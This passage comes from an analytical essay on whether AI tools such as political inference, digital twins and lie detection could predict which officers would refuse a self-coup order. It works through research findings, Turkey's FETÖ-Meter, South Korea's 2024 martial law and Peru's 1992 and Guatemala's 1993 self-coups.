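For example, suppose the test has cleared ten people, who each refuse 10% of the time on average. Nine times in ten, the announcement goes smoothly and each person has a 5% chance of refusing. One time in ten, a court condemns the move within the hour and the chance rises to 55%. Compared with ten independent decisions, this raises the chance that all ten obey from 35% to 54%, but it also raises the chance that five or more refuse from about one in 600 to about one in 14. If the plan could succeed despite two refusals, its chance of success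 falls slightly, from 93% to 89%.

The test's mistakes can also share a cause. If officers throughout the army have learned to write politely about the president, the test may clear dozens of refusers, and the refusal rate among those it clears could be far above 10%.

### Political views in ordinary writing

Language models can often work out which party someone supports, even from writing that is not about politics. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 3,511 Debate.org users who had stated their party and about 2,000 Reddit users. They labeled the Reddit users Republican or Democratic according to which party's forum had received their comments well. They scored the models with F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Guessing would score about 0.5.

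Using posts on general topics, GPT-4o, the better model, scored 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit. The two parties were about equally common in both samples, so these scores mean that the model was right roughly seven or eight times in ten. Posts about religion were more informative than posts about sports or music. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably do better. Five human readers who saw samples of the Reddit users' comments were right 85% of the time on average. The human and model results are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the main advantage of using a model here is cost.

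These users were arguing with strangers online and had little reason to hide their views, unlike officers writing on a military network. Party is also a poor guide to refusal. Mike Pence and several of the state officials who refused to help Trump overturn the 2020 election were Republicans, so a program that identified everyone's party perfectly would have predicted that they would side with him.

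### Predicting a particular person

A digital twin is a language model that is given information about a particular person and meant to answer questions as that person would. This is closer to the individual forecast a president wants for each commander.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) created a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a model that person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. They then asked the participants and their twins new questions in 19 preregistered studies. These covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a news article or apply for a job.

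The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers and 1 for a perfect match. A model given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, so hundreds of personal answers added almost nothing on this measure.

They helped a little more with telling people apart. The correlation between twins' and people's answers to the same question was about 0.20, compared with 0.145 using demographics alone. This measure is the relevant one for a president who has to choose between commanders, and 0.20 is weak. If answers follow a bell curve and one divides people at the midpoint, a twin with that correlation puts

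1/2 + arcsin(0.20)/π = 56%

of them on the correct side. A loyalty test that was right 56% of the time would raise the chance that ten cleared people all obey from 3% to about 5%.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a more encouraging experiment with twins built from interviews. The experiment compared each twin's accuracy with how consistently the person gave the same answers two weeks later, so a score of 1.0 would mean that the twin matched the person's own consistency. The twins scored 0.83 on a general survey of attitudes, where predictions from demographics alone scored 0.74, but only 0.66 on economic games, in which people make choices about money. Refusing an order is also a choice, so if choices are generally harder to predict than opinions, loyalty will be harder to forecast than the survey score suggests.

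Peng and colleagues add that the high correlations from this experiment compare one person's answers across many questions. A twin can score well on this measure just by giving popular answers, but that would not help a president decide between two generals.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem when models estimated people's personality traits from their writing. Many estimates stayed close to the population average, which could still give a low average error because most people are close to average. GPT-4 did better in some cases.

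A loyalty test could look accurate for the same reason. If 5% of officers would refuse, a program that calls every officer loyal is right 95% of the time but never finds a refuser. Its seller could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. The calculations above avoid this problem because they use a test that is right equally often for refusers and for everyone else.

### Email and computer records

Employers also have reasons to predict disloyalty, since staff may quit or steal. In 2017, Peter Gloor and colleagues compared 18 months of email from 866 managers at a large services company, 111 of whom quit. On average, those who quit had been less central to the company's email network and less engaged in their conversations, and their habits began to change about five months before they left. An average difference between groups is not enough to reliably predict whether a particular manager will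 quit. People also usually plan their resignations over weeks or months, while an officer ordered to close a parliament may have an hour to decide whether to obey.

Insider-threat detection looks for employees who misuse their access, for example by copying confidential files. *RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language-model system matched or beat earlier methods on two public test datasets. At the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, the system cut the manual work of reviewing security logs by about 90%. This is good evidence that AI lets a few people do the work of many, but little evidence of how accurately it identifies real offenders. The paper notes that examples of real insider threats are scarce.

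Researchers often make up for a lack of real data with synthetic data. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) used artificial computer logs in which 1% of the records represented threats. If a system correctly classifies 99% of threats and 99% of harmless records, half of its alarms are right at that rate, but only about 1% are right when one record in 10,000 is a threat.

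Likely refusers are probably more common than thieves, so this problem would be milder for a president. However, people who would refuse a future order don't leave traces in the logs the way thieves do.

### Catching people who pretend

Lie detection might catch officers who hide their opposition to the president and whom other methods miss. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) puts unaided humans' accuracy at detecting lies at about 54%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. It also notes that automated systems still transfer poorly to new settings because signs of lying differ between people, cultures and contexts.

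Computers detect lies better than people do on average. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 25 years of attempts to detect lies from words alone and combined results from 3,653 models. The models averaged 74.4% accuracy when true and false statements were equally common. Manual methods reach about 70%, and Loconte and colleagues suspect that accuracy has a ceiling of 70–75%, which current research practices are unlikely to raise.

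Large language models did no better than older statistical methods, though only 12 of the reports in this part of the analysis used language models. The newest models are much more capable than most of those tested, but better models may not solve the problem, because only about one report in eight used statements that researchers could fully verify as true or false. Without such statements, it is hard to train a model to detect lies or to test whether it can.

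Accuracy also varied widely between studies. After adjusting for other features of the studies, Loconte and colleagues estimate an accuracy of 62% for offline experiments and about 80% for online ones. Models were less accurate on data from a different source than their training data. When 90% of the statements were of one kind, the average model was right 83.6% of the time, less than the 90% it would have achieved by always guessing the more common kind.

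Fake reviews are the most common material in this research, but they are not much like feigned loyalty. Statements from real trials and opinions about friends are closer. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes a test in which accuracy was nearly 80% for the trial statements but only slightly above chance for the opinions. An officer who praises a president he dislikes is also giving a false opinion about a person. The trial figure may be too high, because researchers who use trial transcripts sometimes infer who lied from the court's decision.

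*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) tested detectors on people who argued for things they did not believe. Models that had performed well on other data fell to near chance. Language models tended to label most of the arguments truthful, partly because they relied on whether the facts were correct. An official defending a policy he privately opposes could easily use accurate facts. When made to reason step by step, the language models instead labeled too many arguments deceptive.

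Careful liars also mix in a lot of truth. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) tested models on mostly true accounts that contained some lies, and the best model was right 64% of the time. If a loyalty test were that accurate, the chance that ten people it cleared would all obey would be about 12%.

The polygraph, an older method, records a person's breathing, pulse and sweating during questioning. In 2003, the US National Research Council concluded that it was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees, but some agencies, including the Pentagon, have continued to use it.

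Even a perfect lie detector would pass an officer who honestly expects to obey and changes his mind on the day.

### Turkey's loyalty spreadsheet

Turkey has come closer than most countries to scoring its whole officer corps for loyalty. The government blamed the failed coup of July 2016 on Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States, and looked for his followers. His movement denies involvement. *Algorithmic persecution in Turkey’s post-coup crackdown* (Turkut and Yıldız, 2021) describes a tool that the navy began using that September, which became known as the FETÖ-Meter after the government's acronym for the movement.

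The FETÖ-Meter was an Excel spreadsheet. Its designer, Rear Admiral Cihat Yaycı, said it helped decision makers uncover "crypto" Gülenists, officers who concealed their allegiance. According to state media, the navy used it to profile at least 810,000 people, with data from sixteen ministries and twenty-five other public bodies.

Each person received points for facts about his private life, career, associations and relatives. A score below 1 meant monitoring, and a score from 1 to 2 meant a thorough investigation. From 2 to 3, the navy was to suspend or dismiss the person, and at 3 or above it was to dismiss him. Yaycı said the highest possible score was ten. Accounts of the number of main criteria range from 58, on a score card that a pro-government journalist published, to the 97 that Yaycı himself mentioned. The card included these:

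| Fact about the officer | Points |
|---|---|
| Used or downloaded the messaging app ByLock | 4.000 |
| Donated to an organization that the government later closed | 3.000 |
| Took part in the coup attempt, or was suspected of it | 1.800–3.000 |
| Had a relative whom the government dismissed by emergency decree | 0.050–2.500 |
| Had unusual changes in foreign-language exam grades | 0.800–1.500 |
| Received high ratings from superiors | 0.200–0.600 |
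| Received an early promotion | 0.100–0.300 |
| Divorced in 2015 or 2016 | 0.150 |
| Married after a very short engagement, or none | 0.050 |

An officer scored more points for having a messaging app than for joining the coup. Professional success also added points. If the points simply add up, an officer with no link to Gülen could reach 2.5, enough for suspension or dismissal, through top marks from military school, excellent ratings, an early promotion, general staff training, a NATO post and a spell as a senior commander's aide.

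Babacan's *Software to identify Gülenists within the military* reports that the scoring penalized "suspiciously rapid promotions", because the government believed that the movement had helped its own people rise. But even if many Gülenists did rise quickly, capable officers do too, and the spreadsheet could not distinguish between them.

In December 2017, Turkish prosecutors found that another app had redirected 11,480 phone users to ByLock's servers without their knowledge, DW reported. Turkey had identified 215,000 ByLock users by then, according to Reuters' *Turkey to review 11,480 cases linked to app used by coup suspects* (2017), so about one in 19 was wrongly identified. On the FETÖ-Meter, a ByLock record alone was enough for dismissal, which made this error rate more serious than it might be for one clue among many.

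The government also claimed that only Gülenists had used ByLock. Statewatch and Arrested Lawyers Initiative's *Algorithmic persecution and unfair trials in Turkey* (2024) cites several forensic experts who rejected this, and notes that people had downloaded the app more than 100,000 times from Google's public store. In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a Turkish court had detained a former police officer without enough information to conclude that only the movement used ByLock. In 2023, the European court's Grand Chamber found that Turkish courts' treatment of ByLock evidence created a near-automatic presumption of guilt. It called the problem systemic, with about 8,500 similar applications pending.

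No court appears to have ruled on the FETÖ-Meter, but judges have rejected dismissals based on similar reasoning. An employee of Turkey's state research council lost his job partly because the managers who had recruited him were later convicted. The European Court of Human Rights objected that Turkish judges had relied on such external factors without examining whether he had done anything concrete, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *European rights court rules Turkey violated fair trial rights over post-coup dismissal*. The center, an advocacy group, also reports in *Turkey’s top court faults dismissal based on secret-witness files alleging Gülen links* that the Constitutional Court ordered a retrial for a police officer because the authorities had not sufficiently verified a secret witness's files about him.

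Turkut and Yıldız interviewed ten dismissed members of the armed forces. Records showed that one had used ByLock for 96 hours without a break, which an expert witness told the court was impossible. Another learned after his dismissal that the intelligence service had found no trace of the app on his phone. A third supposedly had an account in 2017 at a bank that had closed in 2016. The researchers found the ten through personal contacts, and all had left Turkey and denied any link to the movement, so their cases show what kinds of mistakes occurred but not how common they were.

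A government commission that reviewed public-service dismissals gives a rough idea of how common mistakes were. By May 2021, it had accepted 14,072 of the 115,130 appeals it had decided, or about 12%. Turkut and Yıldız cite evidence that the commission was neither independent nor transparent, so the true share could be much higher. However, most of these people were civilians, whom the government had selected for dismissal using other criteria.

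The pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah (2018) called the FETÖ-Meter a success because it had identified 4,500 suspects in the navy. That figure doesn't measure how many of the suspects were secret members of the Gülen movement, and nobody outside the movement has a reliable membership list to check them against. Daily Sabah later reported an official total of 24,706 people expelled from the armed forces by November 2022. That is nearly three times the number of soldiers who took part in the coup attempt, which the military put at 8,651. The government was also looking for hidden supporters, so the difference does not prove that the others were innocent.

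AI could combine such records much better than a spreadsheet with hand-picked weights, but it would still need correctly labelled examples to learn from. A model trained on Turkey's dismissals would learn to predict whom the government dismisses, including people it dismisses by mistake. It would also be predicting membership of the Gülen movement, and a member might carry out an illegal order from the president that an officer outside the movement might refuse.

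### Almost no past cases to learn from

Training and testing a model to predict refusal would require records of many people who received an unlawful order, including what they had written beforehand and what they did. Chin and Wright's list contains 46 self-coup attempts in about eighty years, most of them from before officials left large digital records. The attempts also took place in different countries and languages, under different constitutions. Loconte and colleagues found that lie detectors were less accurate on unfamiliar data, which suggests that a model trained on records from one country might also be less accurate in another.

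With few cases, a president cannot tell how accurate his test is. If he had seen ten officers respond to such an order, and the test had predicted eight of them correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97% (a 95% confidence interval). The chance that ten cleared people all obey would then be anywhere from about 1% to almost 90%. With 100 officers and 80 correct predictions, the accuracy range narrows to 71–87%, but no president is likely to have 100 such cases from his own army.

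Surveys could supply many more answers, but only about what people say they would do. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s give reason to doubt such answers. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. Students whom Milgram asked to predict the outcome thought that about 1% of people would continue to the strongest shock, but 26 of the 40 volunteers did. In another version, two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to continue, and only 4 of 40 volunteers went to the end.

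Nothing suggests that Milgram's two groups of volunteers held different opinions about hurting strangers. The rate of full obedience was 65% in one group and 10% in the other because of what they saw other people do, and a test of their opinions would not have predicted the difference. The volunteers were civilians in a laboratory, and officers have legal training and much more to lose, so the percentages will not apply to officers. But the students expected far too many refusals, and a president who took his officers' stated principles at face value could make the same mistake and abandon a self-coup that they would have carried out.

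## South Korea in 2024: generals were screened and the self-coup failed

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, but he gave up six hours later. South Korea's army left an unusually detailed record of how its officers responded to an unlawful order. Investigators say the country's military counterintelligence service compiled files on generals' politics in the year before, and prosecutors accuse its chief of holding back generals who opposed martial law. If these allegations are true, the case is the closest modern test of whether screening officers helps a leader who is about to break the law.

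### The service that reported on officers

The Defense Counterintelligence Command looked for spies and security risks inside the armed forces and also wrote reports on generals being considered for promotion. The Corruption Investigation Office, which investigates senior officials, seized some of these reports when it raided the command's Personnel Security Office in May 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *CIO Investigates Allegations of Counterintelligence Command Compiling Generals' Political Inclinations*. If the people who decide on promotions trust its reports, a service like this can damage an officer's career even without the power to dismiss him.

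Chun Doo-hwan headed its predecessor, the Defense Security Command, when he seized control of the army in December 1979. GIGA recounts that in early 2017, while the Constitutional Court was deciding whether to remove President Park Geun-hye, her defense minister had the command draw up a martial law plan for suppressing protests if the court reinstated her. The plan included keeping the Assembly from reaching the quorum it needed to end martial law, according to *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* (2024). The next president, Moon Jae-in, reformed the security services, and Yoon later reversed the reforms.

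Yeo In-hyung took over the command in November 2023. He had gone to the same high school as Yoon and Kim Yong-hyun, who then headed the Presidential Security Service and later became defense minister.

### What investigators say the command compiled

The files on generals reportedly contained personal information, political leanings and an assessment of how close each was to the Democratic Party, then the main opposition. They covered serving officers in the army, navy and air force, as well as retired generals in line for defense ministry jobs. Several members of the command told investigators that the blacklist began after Yeo arrived. The investigators believed the command had regularly reported it to Kim since his time at the Presidential Security Service. In June 2025, they planned to find out whether it had also reached Yoon.

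Another list named more than 30 military lawyers with supposed ties to Choi Kang-wook, an opposition politician and former military lawyer. The Asia Business Daily's *Defense Counterintelligence Command Investigation Headquarters Launches Probe into "Defense Counterintelligence Command Blacklist"* reports that the defense ministry said the command had held an internal inspection and taken personnel measures against everyone involved.

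The document most relevant to a self-coup is a review of generals that the Personnel Security Office prepared between March and September 2024. A special prosecutor alleges that Yeo In-hyung had his staff plan appointments on the assumption that he and two other commanders, all of whom later led the martial law operation, would keep their posts. The prosecutor also accuses Yeo of denying promotion to generals who opposed martial law, according to Financial News' *'DCC Blacklist' Yeo In-hyung* (2026).

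In October 2024 Yeo also allegedly ordered background checks on about 25 military judges to work out their inclinations. Under martial law, South Korean military courts can try civilians, so these judges would have mattered in the weeks after a successful self-coup. In November 2023 he allegedly had his staff give the Presidential Security Service information on 59 people linked to the Personnel Security Office, including where they came from. If he did, the president's guards were checking people linked to the office that screened the generals.

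Yeo refused to answer prosecutors' questions about the review in September 2026 because he faces a separate trial over it, but he said that an earlier defense minister, Shin Won-sik, had ordered it. Shin denies this. Yeo also argued that the review could not have been preparation for martial law, because the candidates for chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff included General Kang Ho-pil. According to the document, Kang had opposed martial law that summer and said he intended to retire.

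This counts against the claim that the review excluded every opponent. But by Yeo's own account, his office recorded a general's opinion of martial law months before Yoon declared it.

In August 2026, prosecutors filed charges accusing Yeo of listing senior officers with connections to politicians who are now in power and using the list to disadvantage those officers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Special Prosecutor Files Additional Charges Against Yeo Inhyeong Over Military 'Blacklist'*. Like party loyalty, an officer's connection to a politician may be a poor predictor of whether he would disobey an order.

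### Where the trials stand

Courts have convicted both Yoon and Yeo, but no court appears to have ruled on the blacklist. The table shows the legal position as of 4 December 2026.

| Defendant | Charge | Latest ruling | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon | Leading an insurrection | Life in prison (February 2026) | Appeal ruling due on 26 January 2027 |
| Yoon | Obstructing his own arrest and denying ministers their say on martial law | Seven years (July 2026) | Final |
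| Yoon | Sending drones into North Korea to create a pretext | 23 years on appeal, down from 30 (December 2026) | Not known |
| Yeo | Playing a key role in the insurrection | 18 years (September 2026) | Not known |
| Yeo | The same drone operation | 10 years on appeal, down from 15 (December 2026) | Not known |
| Yeo | Using a blacklist in personnel decisions | None | Awaiting a verdict |
| Yeo | Changing a martial law plan to make it easier to arrest politicians | None | Trial opened in November 2026 |

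South Korea's Supreme Court upheld Yoon's seven-year prison sentence (ABC News, *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026), and he received a reduced 23-year term on the North Korea drone incursion charges (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026). Prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty in the main case (Hong Yeon-woo, *How Far the Courts Have Come Since That Night*, 2026). Yeo denies every charge in the newest trial and says prosecutors have indicted him twice for the same thing (Baek Seung-eun, *Yeo In-hyung Denies All Charges at First Hearing*, 2026).

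Yoon denies that this was a self-coup and says he was using a power the constitution gave him, but the Supreme Court has ruled that the declaration amounted to insurrection. In November 2026 the court also sent the case of Yoon's former prime minister back to a lower court, holding that prosecutors must strictly prove that a defendant meant to subvert the constitution when he acted. The main issue in the remaining trials is therefore likely to be what each defendant understood that night.

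### The night of 3 December

Yoon announced martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. The army chief, Park An-su, became martial law commander and issued a decree banning all political activity. He also asked the police to close the Assembly, and they kept everyone out, including legislators. The Special Warfare Command and the Capital Defense Command sent troops there. Soldiers from the Defense Intelligence Command went to the National Election Commission, where they were supposed to detain staff and secure the servers. More troops went to the commission's buildings than to the Assembly. Yeo's command organized teams to arrest politicians.

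Delays in moving the troops gave legislators time to enter parliament, and the speaker climbed a wall to get in. Opposition leader Lee Jae-myung livestreamed his rush there and asked people to come and defend it. Many came and physically kept soldiers out of the main hall. According to the September 2026 verdict, Yoon told Lee Jin-woo, head of the Capital Defense Command, to have legislators carried out one at a time. Lee Jin-woo passed the order on, but his men did not follow it.

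Just after 1 a.m., 190 legislators voted unanimously to end martial law. Financial News' *Military identifies 180 personnel over martial law involvement* (2026) reports that a defense ministry inquiry found the Martial Law Command kept looking for more units to send after the vote. At about 4:30 a.m., Yoon announced that he would lift martial law.

The judges who sentenced the commanders gave Lee Jin-woo some credit for telling his men to go unarmed. Park had also forbidden the special forces to use tasers or blank rounds. But the judges attributed the lack of violence largely to the citizens who resisted and to the field commanders and soldiers who carried out their orders half-heartedly (Choi Ki-cheol, 2026, *Martial-Law Commanders All Get Prison Terms*).

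Some soldiers did not know their mission. Members of an elite special forces unit had heard only that the situation with North Korea was serious, according to *The Soldier and the Democratic State*. They were then confronted by unarmed civilians at South Korea's parliament.

### A colonel who stalled

Colonel Yoo Jae-won, an officer in Yeo's own command, provided one of the clearest examples of stalling. He was ordered to secure hard disks at the election commission and a polling company, but reportedly spent the time elsewhere. He later testified that he had judged the order unlawful and objected to it. The defense ministry still suspended him for two months for his part in martial law. Choi Yong-rak (2026) reports in *Court Cancels Two-Month Suspension of Officer* that the Seoul Administrative Court cancelled the suspension on 17 September 2026 without giving its reasons in court. The ruling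 was the first in seven such lawsuits by officers.

The blacklist allegations concern generals, military lawyers and judges, and there is no sign that anyone assessed how a colonel like Yoo would respond to such an order. The command either could not foresee refusal even among its own officers or did not try to.

Other officers carried out similar orders. On 30 October 2026, a court acquitted eight of them, including the head of Yoo's division, of playing key roles in the insurrection. According to *Soldiers in Insurrection Acquitted* (Ra Chang-hyeon, 2026), a spokesman for the governing Democratic Party, which condemned the ruling, said the judges had accepted that officers did not realize the orders were unlawful. If the spokesman described the ruling correctly, Yoo may have differed from his superior in how he read the law that night. A file on either man's politics would probably not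 have shown that difference.

### Four commanders and one consonant

About a month before martial law, Yeo typed a note on his phone about the "common opinion" of four people, identified only by Korean initials. Prosecutors and Yeo agree that three of the initials stand for the commanders of special warfare, capital defense and counterintelligence. They disagree about the first, a consonant that sounds like J. Prosecutors think that it refers to the intelligence command and that the four had agreed to take part. Yeo testified that it meant General Kang of the Ground Operations Command and that all four opposed martial law, according to Kim Da-un (2026), in *The "J" in Yeo's Memo Is Kang Ho-pil*.

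Yeo has an obvious interest in his version, and the court that convicted him two weeks later found that he had prepared for martial law over a long period. But both versions weaken the claim that surveillance of loyalty is the incumbent's main advantage. If the commanders had agreed to join, Yoon and Kim could have learned this by talking to them, and GIGA describes several secret meetings during 2024 between the commanders and Kim, some of which Yoon attended. If the commanders were opposed, three of them helped anyway, so an accurate report of their opinions would have led to the wrong prediction about their behavior.

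Kang may be an even better example of opinion failing to predict conduct. Yeo says Kang was ready to leave the army over martial law. Yet prosecutors have charged Kang with a key role in the insurrection, alleging that he called in his senior staff that night and ordered them to form regional martial law commands. A court had earlier refused to issue a warrant for his arrest, and he may well be innocent. But if the charge is true, anyone who had expected him to defect because of his views would have been wrong.

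Prosecutors and Yeo still disagree about whether this short note records support or opposition, even after two years of investigation and with the writer available to testify. Software reading the commanders' messages would have encountered the same kind of ambiguity, without being able to ask the commanders what they meant.

### Did the screening work?

The top commanders at first did what Yoon needed. The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reports that all five whom the court sentenced in September 2026 had sent troops or issued orders that aided the operation. Screening may have helped by keeping reliable men in place and doubtful ones away from them.

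It is hard to say how much the screening helped Yoon, because he had other ways to secure loyalty. He appointed people from his old school. Roh Sang-won, a retired intelligence commander, reportedly recruited serving officers through personal ties and his influence over promotions. According to the special prosecutor, the review started from the assumption that three of the commanders would stay. That suggests it was more useful for protecting a group Yoon had already chosen than for deciding whom to choose. Nobody can know what the generals he allegedly passed over would have done in their place.

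Park's conduct fits the view that an incumbent's advantage comes mostly from holding office. The court found too little evidence that he had joined in planning martial law, but he issued the decree as soon as Yoon's government put him in charge. The police also closed the gates after seeing that decree, and nobody seems to have needed to predict either action beforehand.

However, holding office did not secure Yoon obedience throughout the chain of command. His success depended on people far below the generals, who had to break into a building, push through a crowd and drag out elected politicians. The known files did not cover them. Perhaps Yoon knew that his commanders were reliable and assumed that the rest of the army was too. If so, surveillance may have misled him, but this remains a guess without evidence that he saw the files.

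Predicting legislators' votes could have done little to help Yoon. The Assembly has 300 members, and 151 of them can demand an end to martial law. Since 190 voted against him, he needed his soldiers to keep at least 40 of them out to block the motion. Only 18 of the 190 came from his own party, so the motion would have passed even if he had identified all 18 beforehand and won them over. He also did not need surveillance to know how the opposition would vote. In his closing statement on appeal, he said he had expected the Assembly to demand an end to martial law (Choi Ki-cheol, 2026, *Yoon in Final Statement: "Not a Self-Coup"*).

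GIGA argues that loyal men in crucial commands made the attempt possible, and that it failed only because opposition parties and civil society resisted quickly and together. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*, written within weeks of the event, instead suggests that only the military's self-restraint stopped Yoon.

Each account probably goes too far in saying "only". If the troops had sealed the building before legislators arrived, a crowd outside might not have been able to get the legislators in. If no crowd had come, hesitant soldiers would have had less reason to hold back and would have found it harder to explain to their superiors why they had not reached the main hall. The trial judges named both causes, which seems closer to the truth.

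The evidence on expectations is also mixed. Lee Jae-myung's livestream and the vote gave everyone the same news at once, much as a broadcast does in Singh's theory of coups. But Yoo and others stalled before they could have known which side would win.

There is little sign that Yoon used what he knew about his officers to time the self-coup. GIGA cites Kim's testimony that Yoon linked the timing to opposition moves against his wife, who faced several investigations. The appeals court in the drone case found that he had approved the flights over North Korea to create the conditions for martial law. Creating those conditions would not have required him to know which officers were wavering.

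From July 2024, opposition politicians also challenged Yoon's appointments to the defense ministry and key commands, and some asked whether martial law was coming. Most people dismissed this as partisan talk. Still, when a president appoints loyalists to the posts he needs for a self-coup, his opponents can see which posts to watch.

The self-coup may also have failed because it was poorly prepared. The court that sentenced Yoon to life said that the plan did not appear to be very meticulous and that he had tried to limit the use of force, according to Han Su-hyeon (2026), in *"Insurrection Leader" Yoon Gets Life at First Trial*. According to GIGA, a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded. Better information about officers would have been only part of such an attempt, and moving the troops before announcing martial law might have helped Yoon more.

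### What AI could have changed

Nobody is known to have used AI to screen South Korean officers. The command seems to have used ordinary methods, such as personnel records, background checks and reports on who knew whom.

AI could have made it easier to screen officers further down the ranks. After the self-coup, the defense ministry had more than 120 people spend six months examining about 860 officers in 24 units and agencies, and found that about 180 were involved. AI could read the official messages of 860 officers in hours, so a small staff could have kept files on colonels as well as generals. If Yoon had learned from those files that many field officers took legal limits seriously, he might have sent different units or dropped the plan.

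A system that tracked officers' phones could also have helped during the night itself. It could have shown that Yoo was not where he was supposed to be, without having to predict his behavior. But Yoon had only about two and a half hours between his announcement and the vote, and somebody would still have had to find a replacement willing to go.

Yoon's self-coup failed partly because of decisions that AI could not have detected beforehand. Soldiers who thought they were responding to North Korea had not yet formed a view about entering parliament. Many of the citizens who blocked them had presumably not planned to do so. A model might have estimated how many people would come, but Yoon would still have needed a way to get past them.

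South Korea now has an unusually large number of officers whose conduct during a self-coup attempt is partly known, and a future government could try to train a model on that conduct. It would first have to decide how to label officers such as Yoo. He testified that he objected to an unlawful order, but the ministry's disciplinary records list him among the officers it punished for taking part.

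## Whether leaders who succeeded knew who would follow them

Yoon had friends in the top commands and still failed, but one case cannot show how much a leader gains by knowing his commanders. Five other cases allow a rough comparison. Alberto Fujimori of Peru and Kais Saied of Tunisia succeeded. Jorge Serrano of Guatemala lost office within about a week, and Pedro Castillo of Peru within hours. Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil asked his three service commanders for support, and two of them refused.

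### Fujimori and the man who chose his generals

Fujimori won the presidency in 1990 without a strong party or a base in the army. He relied on Vladimiro Montesinos, a lawyer and former captain who had defended him against fraud accusations during the campaign. The army had discharged Montesinos in 1976 after accusations that he sold military secrets, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Peru's Fujimori*.

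*El Servicio de Inteligencia Nacional*, a chapter of the Peruvian Supreme Court's judgment against Fujimori for human rights crimes, concludes that Montesinos dominated the armed forces and the intelligence agencies by the end of 1990. Officially he only advised the National Intelligence Service, but in practice he ran it. He proposed new chiefs for the army and the police, and Fujimori appointed them. Senior officers could reach the president only through Montesinos.

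In November 1991, Fujimori issued a decree that let him appoint the service commanders directly and keep them as long as he liked. Another decree required public and private bodies to give the intelligence service any information it requested, under threat of prosecution. Congress repealed the second decree that December, so an older and weaker law formally applied when Fujimori closed Congress on 5 April 1992. The repeal may have made little practical difference, since General Rodolfo Robles testified that Montesinos had exercised such powers from the start.

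The court describes control over appointments and over the information that reached the president, but it does not mention anyone tapping commanders' phones before the self-coup. Montesinos's service later became notorious for wiretapping, so he may have tapped their phones too, but he had simpler ways to find out which generals would object.

In *El Cuento del Golpe*, a column in the magazine *Caretas*, Rospigliosi (1996) names four generals whom Montesinos and his allies pushed out. In November 1990, Montesinos invented an accusation against Juan Fernández Dávila, who was in line to command the army, and leaked it to the press. Nicolás Hermoza, who had already joined the plot, took over the army in December 1991 and promptly retired Jaime Salinas Sedó, Luis Palomino and José Pastor Vives, who would otherwise have led it. Rospigliosi calls all four institutionalists, meaning officers who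 put the army's rules above politics. Generals who have served together for decades tend to know which of their colleagues are institutionalists, so Hermoza could probably have listed them from memory.

At least one of the four seems to have been a real danger to Fujimori. Salinas Sedó led a failed attempt to depose him in November 1992. But Salinas Sedó may have turned against Fujimori because he lost his career and saw the president close Congress, so the attempt does not prove that he would have refused in April.

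On the morning of Peru's self-coup, Montesinos and Hermoza made the case for it to the heads of the country's five military regions. They said that Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency, was about to take power unless the government closed Congress and took control of the courts. Rospigliosi says the intelligence service had captured papers that showed how weak the group was. He cites fewer than 2,000 members in Lima, including militias, against at least 100,000 soldiers and police. Many officers already believed that legislators and judges were obstructing the war, so they were ready to believe Montesinos. He needed to know about a grievance that most of the army shared openly, which is much easier to learn than each commander's private intentions.

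Fujimori does not seem to have chosen the date by tracking loyalty. According to Rospigliosi, the plotters had planned to act in June but moved early because Fujimori's wife, Susana Higuchi, had made damaging accusations that Congress might have investigated.

Palmer argues in *Perú 1992* that Fujimori planned the self-coup carefully and weighed its costs. It was also widely popular, as Mauceri notes in *State Reform, Coalitions, and the Neoliberal Autogolpe in Peru*, and this made it safer for officers to go along. The Peruvian journal *Argumentos* (1993) describes the army's commitment as an exchange of loyalties in which Fujimori and the commanders he had co-opted needed each other, which is more a bargain than a forecast of who would follow him. Years later, despite having a powerful intelligence service, the regime still had officers sign a statement of loyalty, which the anthropologist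 Carlos Iván Degregori, in testimony to the court, called an "act of subjection".

### Serrano's support lasted about a week

On 25 May 1993, Serrano dissolved Guatemala's Congress and Supreme Court. According to Martínez in *The Coup All Knew Was Coming*, he faced growing protests, pressure from the army and a possible corruption trial. The Christian Science Monitor's *Guatemala's Suspension of Democratic Rule Follows Precedent Set by Peru's Fujimori* reported that he acted with the backing of the powerful military. An adviser who told Serrano on 24 May that the army would support him would have been right for only a few days.

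Guatemala's dissolved Congress called on the armed forces to remove President Jorge Serrano, and demonstrators defied a ban on protests. Military police used tear gas against one crowd but left a larger march alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Guatemalans Protest Leader's Power Grab*. Business leaders worried about boycotts and losing preferential access to the American market, the magazine Envío reported.

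The Constitutional Court also ruled against Serrano and then ordered his interior and defense ministers to help enforce the ruling. According to the IACL-AIDC Blog's *The Court as a Stronghold for Democracy*, public opposition and support from the army and business made enforcement possible. About a week after the self-coup began, the defense minister announced that Serrano had stepped down. The army then accepted Vice President Gustavo Espina, but withdrew its support three days after he took over. The Constitutional Court ruled that Espina could not be president because he had taken part in the self-coup.

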